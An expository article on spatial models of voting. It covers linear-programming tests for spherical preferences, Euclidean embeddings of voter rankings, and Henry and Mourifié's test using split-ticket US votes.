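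## Testing spherical preferences on voters and finite data

In the spatial model of voting, each policy or candidate is a point, and each voter prefers whichever is nearer to her ideal point. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described shops competing for customers along a street, and in 1957 Anthony Downs applied the idea to political parties on a left–right scale. The political scientist Donald Stokes criticised the model in 1963, partly because voters also judge parties by things everyone wants, such as honest government.

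If nearness means Euclidean distance, the voter satisfies orthogonal independence. Her preferences must therefore be separable across issues, and a deviation of a billion must count the same on every issue and in either direction. The axiom cannot accommodate Stokes's objection, because if we added a candidate's honesty as a coordinate, and more honesty never made the voter worse off, the axiom would allow only linear preferences.

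Milyo makes a similar argument against Euclidean policy preferences as he does against separable ones. *A problem with Euclidean preferences in spatial models of politics* (Milyo, 2000) shows that maximising a strictly quasi-concave utility function under a linear budget constraint cannot produce Euclidean preferences over public spending.

### Testing one voter's choices

Suppose we know the positions of the options and observe one voter's choices. Since every spherical preference has a utility of the form c‖x‖² + v·x, a strict preference for x over y means that

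c(‖x‖² − ‖y‖²) + v·(x − y) > 0.

The inequality is linear in its only unknowns, c and the entries of v. If a choice shows only that x is at least as good as y, we replace > with ≥. Looking for a c and v that satisfy all the inequalities is a routine linear programming problem. The choices fit a spherical preference if and only if such a c and v exist.

Two choices can be enough to rule out every spherical preference. Let a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), so that a adds two billion to schools and b adds one billion to hospitals. The vector d = (1, 2, 0) is orthogonal to their difference. Suppose a voter chooses a over b, but chooses b + d = (1, 3, 0) over a + d = (3, 2, 0), and that both choices reveal strict preferences. The squared lengths of a and b are 4 and 1, and those of b + d and a + d are 10 and 13. The two inequalities are therefore

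3c + 2v₁ − v₂ > 0 and −3c − 2v₁ + v₂ > 0.

Adding them gives 0 > 0, so no c and v satisfy both.

This voter may still have an ideal point. If her utility is 10x₁ − 4x₁² − x₂² − x₃², she prefers a (4) to b (−1) and b + d (−3) to a + d (−10), which matches both of her choices. With this utility, her ideal is 1.25 billion more for schools and no other change, and she gives schools four times the weight of each other issue. We can test for ellipsoids in the same way, because general quadratic utility is also linear in its coefficients.

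Choices can also fail the test when no pair of them differs by an orthogonal shift. Suppose only school spending varies, and a voter prefers 1 billion to 2 billion, 5 to 3, and 6 to 7. If she has an ideal point, it must be below 1.5 by her first choice and above 4 by her second. If she has a worst point instead, it must be below 4 by her second choice and above 6.5 by her third. Linear utility fails too, because she prefers less spending in the first choice and more in the second. So no spherical preference fits all three choices, although some spherical preference fits any two of them.

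In this example, the chosen amounts 1, 5 and 6 have the same sum as the rejected amounts 2, 3 and 7, and so do their squares (62). Chambers and Echenique prove that every failure has this form. Choices are inconsistent with every spherical preference if and only if we can weight them so that the chosen and rejected options have the same average position and the same average squared length, with some weight on a strict preference. The average of the utility c‖x‖² + v·x depends only on those two averages, so it would be the same for the chosen and rejected options, but the strict preference requires it to be higher for the chosen ones.

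The test does not allow for mistakes, so one careless answer can produce the same contradiction as a real violation. An analyst with noisy data therefore also needs a statistical model of error.

### Recovering a preference from more choices

When a voter's choices pass the test, many preferences usually fit them. Suppose we know that she has an ideal point and that she prefers the present budget to one with four billion more for schools. Every point on the plane x₁ = 2 is equally far from the two budgets, so her ideal point has x₁ < 2, which means less than two billion more for schools. Each further choice places her ideal point on one side of another plane.

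Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions under which estimates from finite choice experiments converge to a person's true preference. Their framework also covers models with errors. Chambers and Echenique note that it is enough for the set of possible preferences to be compact, as the set of spherical preferences is once we exclude indifference among all options.

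Suppose a voter with a spherical preference makes choices without error, and the pairs she faces eventually come as close as we like to every possible pair. After each choice, the analyst picks any spherical preference that fits her choices so far. By compactness, a subsequence of these estimates converges to a spherical preference, and this limit cannot strictly reverse any of her choices. If the limit differed from her true preference, the two would rank some pair in strictly opposite orders, and by continuity all nearby pairs too. She has faced one of those nearby pairs, so the limit must be her true preference.

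The set of possible preferences must include linear ones for the estimates to converge to a preference in the set. If a voter always wants more money for schools, any finite number of her choices may fit a preference with a distant ideal point, but the estimated preferences still converge to her linear preference.

### A test for other independence axioms

The linear test depends on knowing the formula for utility. In *Revealed Invariant Preference*, Peter Caradonna and Christopher Chambers start from an axiom instead. They take any set of transformations of the options, such as adding a vector or mixing with a lottery, and require that x ≽ y if and only if T(x) ≽ T(y) for every transformation T in the set. They then ask whether some complete and transitive preference satisfies the axiom and agrees with the observed choices.

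The test is simple when the order of the transformations doesn't matter. For full additivity, for example, adding d and then z is the same as adding z and then d. We add to the data every shifted copy of every observed choice, and a suitable preference exists if and only if the enlarged data contain no cycle. The voter above fails this test because shifting her choice of a over b by d ranks a + d above b + d, but she chose b + d.

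The test can also yield predictions. Suppose someone prefers an apple tomorrow to a banana in two days, and an apple in two days to a banana tomorrow. If her ranking of two dated rewards never changes when both are delayed equally, she must prefer an apple today to a banana today. Otherwise a banana would be at least as good as an apple today and on every later day, and her preferences would form a cycle, with each option at least as good as the next: apple tomorrow, banana in two days, apple in two days, banana tomorrow, apple tomorrow.

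Looking for cycles is not enough when the order of the transformations matters. Let x and y be two endless sequences of daily fruit, and suppose that putting the same fruit in front of two sequences never changes their ranking. An apple followed by a banana differs from a banana followed by an apple, so these transformations do not commute. Suppose we observe the following choices:

- apple then x over banana then y, and banana then x over apple then y
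- cherries then y over dragonfruit then x, and dragonfruit then y over cherries then x

The enlarged data contain no cycle, but no suitable preference exists. A complete preference must rank y at least as good as x, or x at least as good as y. The first ranking would create a cycle with the first two choices, and the second would create one with the last two. Caradonna and Chambers handle such cases by recording sets of comparisons that cannot all hold and combining them into further restrictions. Their method, adapted from a technique in automated theorem proving, finds a contradiction whenever one exists.

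The test also extends to transformations that apply to only some of the options. This version covers orthogonal independence, where each shift applies to a single plane of options.

Since this test does not assume continuity, it can accept choices that no spherical preference fits. Under the discontinuous preference −φ(‖x‖²) described earlier, two opposite options close to zero, (t, 0, 0) and (−t, 0, 0), are both better than zero, and zero is better than both (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). A spherical utility would need a positive c to fit the first two rankings and a negative c to fit the last two. The general test accepts these choices because the preference satisfies orthogonal independence.

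### Fitting a map to rankings

An analyst often knows how voters rank the options but not where the options are, and looks for positions that make each voter prefer the nearer of any two options.

Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, proved the Euclidean case of the result that min(n, m − 1) dimensions are always enough for n voters and m options. Peters (2016) explains in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that one can place the options at the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three options and a tetrahedron for four. The lines equally far from two corners of the triangle divide the plane into six regions, one for each strict ranking, so a plane is enough for three options and any number of voters.

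When there are fewer voters than options, another construction gives each voter her own axis. Voter i is at distance k from zero along axis i, and each option's coordinates are its ranks with a minus sign. If voter i ranks an option r-th, its squared distance from her is

k² + 2kr + the sum of the squares of all the voters' ranks for that option.

For large k, the middle term matters most, so options she ranks higher are nearer to her. Zeitlin and Coupette give an example with k = 10. One voter ranks five options A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, D, E, A, C. Option A is then at (−1, −4) and B at (−2, −1). The squared distances to A and B are 137 and 145 for the first voter, at (10, 0), and 197 and 125 for the second, at (0, 10).

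In their 2025 extension to other distances, Zeitlin and Coupette use the same construction for every power p above 1. The k that guarantees a fit grows exponentially in 1/(p − 1) as p approaches 1. City-block distance needs a different construction. For two voters, they prove that a plane is enough under any norm, including norms that do not come from a power p.

With enough dimensions, every set of strict rankings fits, so a successful fit is no evidence that voters care about distance. With fewer dimensions, some sets of rankings don't fit. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each option is last for someone, but on a line the middle option is never the farthest from anyone, so these rankings need two dimensions. In general, a cycle like this with k options needs k − 1 dimensions.

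Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022), in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, used such cycles to calculate how often a low-dimensional map must fail. By their formula, if 100 voters rank four options at random, there is at least a 94 per cent chance that no map in the plane fits the rankings. With eight options, the chance is at least 99.7 per cent. Real voters do not rank at random, so a good fit in one or two dimensions reveals some structure in their opinions.

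It can be very hard to find out whether a fit exists. A voter at w is closer to a than to b if

2w·(b − a) < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

This is linear in w when a and b are known, but it contains products of unknowns when all the positions are unknown. Peters proved that for any fixed number of dimensions above one, the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is therefore NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Fast algorithms exist for a single dimension.

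Peters also showed that some rankings fit a map only if its coordinates have exponentially many digits, so no program can always write out a map in a reasonable time. No finite list of forbidden patterns, like the cycle above, can identify all the rankings that do not fit. With city-block distance, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists whether finding one is also NP-hard as an open question.

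### Votes for president, senator and representative

Researchers can test for spherical preferences without knowing voters' ideal points if an election has several races and the candidates' positions are known. Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, studied Americans who voted for a president, a senator and a representative on the same day. They took the candidates' positions from a standard two-dimensional map based on votes in Congress, with one axis for economic conservatism and one for social issues.

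In each race, the line of points equally far from the two candidates separates their supporters. Three such lines usually divide the plane into seven regions, but there are eight ways to vote, so one of them is impossible under the model. For example, suppose a voter with ideal point (s, t) votes Republican for president if s > 0, for senator if t > 0 and for representative if s + t > 1. Nobody can vote for a Democratic president and senator and a Republican representative, because s + t cannot exceed 1 if neither s nor t is positive. With only two races, all four combinations would be possible, so no vote could contradict the model.

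Henry and Mourifié had survey data on 1,549 voters, of whom 50, or 3.2 per cent, cast an impossible combination of votes.

| Election | Voters | Impossible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 602 | 28 |
| 2004 | 433 | 17 |
| 2008 | 514 | 5 |

The method behind these counts already favours the model. Candidates who had never held office had no position on the map, so Henry and Mourifié gave each one whichever position, among those of candidates from the same party and district, produced the fewest violations.

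Most of the voters hardly tested the model, which limits what can be concluded from the low violation rate of 3.2 per cent. About three quarters chose the same party in all three races. Democrats were almost always to the left of Republicans on the economic axis, so the model allows such a vote from anyone far enough to the left or right. Nearly all the violations must therefore come from the 366 people who split their votes. Almost one in seven of them violated the model, compared with the one in six expected if they had chosen at random among the six ways of splitting a vote.

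Henry and Mourifié still rejected the model at the 99 per cent level when they allowed unequal weights, giving each voter her own elliptical indifference curves with weights and tilts drawn from normal and log-normal distributions. The model fit the data only when they added what political scientists call valence, a random liking for each candidate unrelated to position. The standard deviation of valence had to be at least 0.13. For comparison, the average squared distance was 0.14 between two Republican candidates and 0.62 between a Democrat and a Republican. With the smallest valence that fit the data, the social axis had a third of the weight of the economic axis.

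The results support Stokes's objection, since voters evidently care about more than policy. They do not show that distance is irrelevant, and the amount of valence needed fell by half or more between 2000 and 2008. The test also assumes that voters know where the candidates stand and would place them at the same positions shown on the map.

### Preferences that depend on other issues

Surveys provide a more direct test of separability. A voter who wants a tax cut only if spending also falls may answer a question about taxes differently if the interviewer has just asked about spending. Lacy (2001) derived this effect of question order from a model of how people answer, in *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses*. People's answers may also vary over time, as their idea of the present policy changes.

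*Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (2001) tested the prediction in two survey experiments. Non-separable preferences explained why answers changed with question order, but political knowledge, partisanship and ideology did not. Unstable answers can therefore come from fixed preferences over combinations of policies rather than from a lack of real opinions.

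Later studies found the same dependence elsewhere. Stoetzer and Zittlau's estimates for Dutch voters are an extreme case, with nearly flat ellipses. Finke and Fleig (2013), in *The merits of adding complexity*, found that non-separable preferences were widespread among the actors who negotiate European Union laws.

Non-separable preferences also distort the maps that tests like Henry and Mourifié's rely on. Conventional models assume separable preferences when they estimate legislators' positions from their votes. Binding and Stoetzer, in *Publication in Political Analysis*, describe simulations of legislators with non-separable preferences. The conventional models then produced ideal points that were correlated across issues and gave extra weight to the main axis. Some of the impossible votes could therefore come from errors in the candidates' positions.

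A voter may also be unsure of her own ideal point. *Spatial model of voting* reports that distance from a candidate on the liberal–conservative scale has less effect on the votes of people with inconsistent policy views. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, model a voter who has a ball of possible ideal points and supports a change only if it brings policy closer to all of them. She may choose policy a over b when a is the present policy, and b over a when b is. An analyst who recorded both choices as strict preferences would find a contradiction, although the voter is only undecided.

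Crès and Tvede aim to explain why majority voting is more stable than the standard model predicts. With two issues and three voters who know their ideal points exactly, some majority usually prefers a change, whatever the present policy is. If each voter's ball has a radius of half the distance from its centre to the present policy, there is always a policy that no majority wants to leave. This result is a theorem, and they do not test it on real voters.

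Humphreys and Laver's question of whether voters use Euclidean or city-block distance also remains open. Thorburn and colleagues cite several papers that suggest voters use city-block distance, and *Foundations of spatial preferences* (Eguia 2011) characterises the preferences that weighted city-block distance can represent. Choices between options with known positions can settle the question, but maps with enough dimensions to fit any rankings cannot. Suppose a voter's ideal budget is the present one, but they must accept either two billion more each for schools and hospitals or 3.5 billion more for schools alone. The first option is nearer to the present budget in Euclidean distance (about 2.8 against 3.5), but the second is nearer in city-block distance (3.5 against 4).
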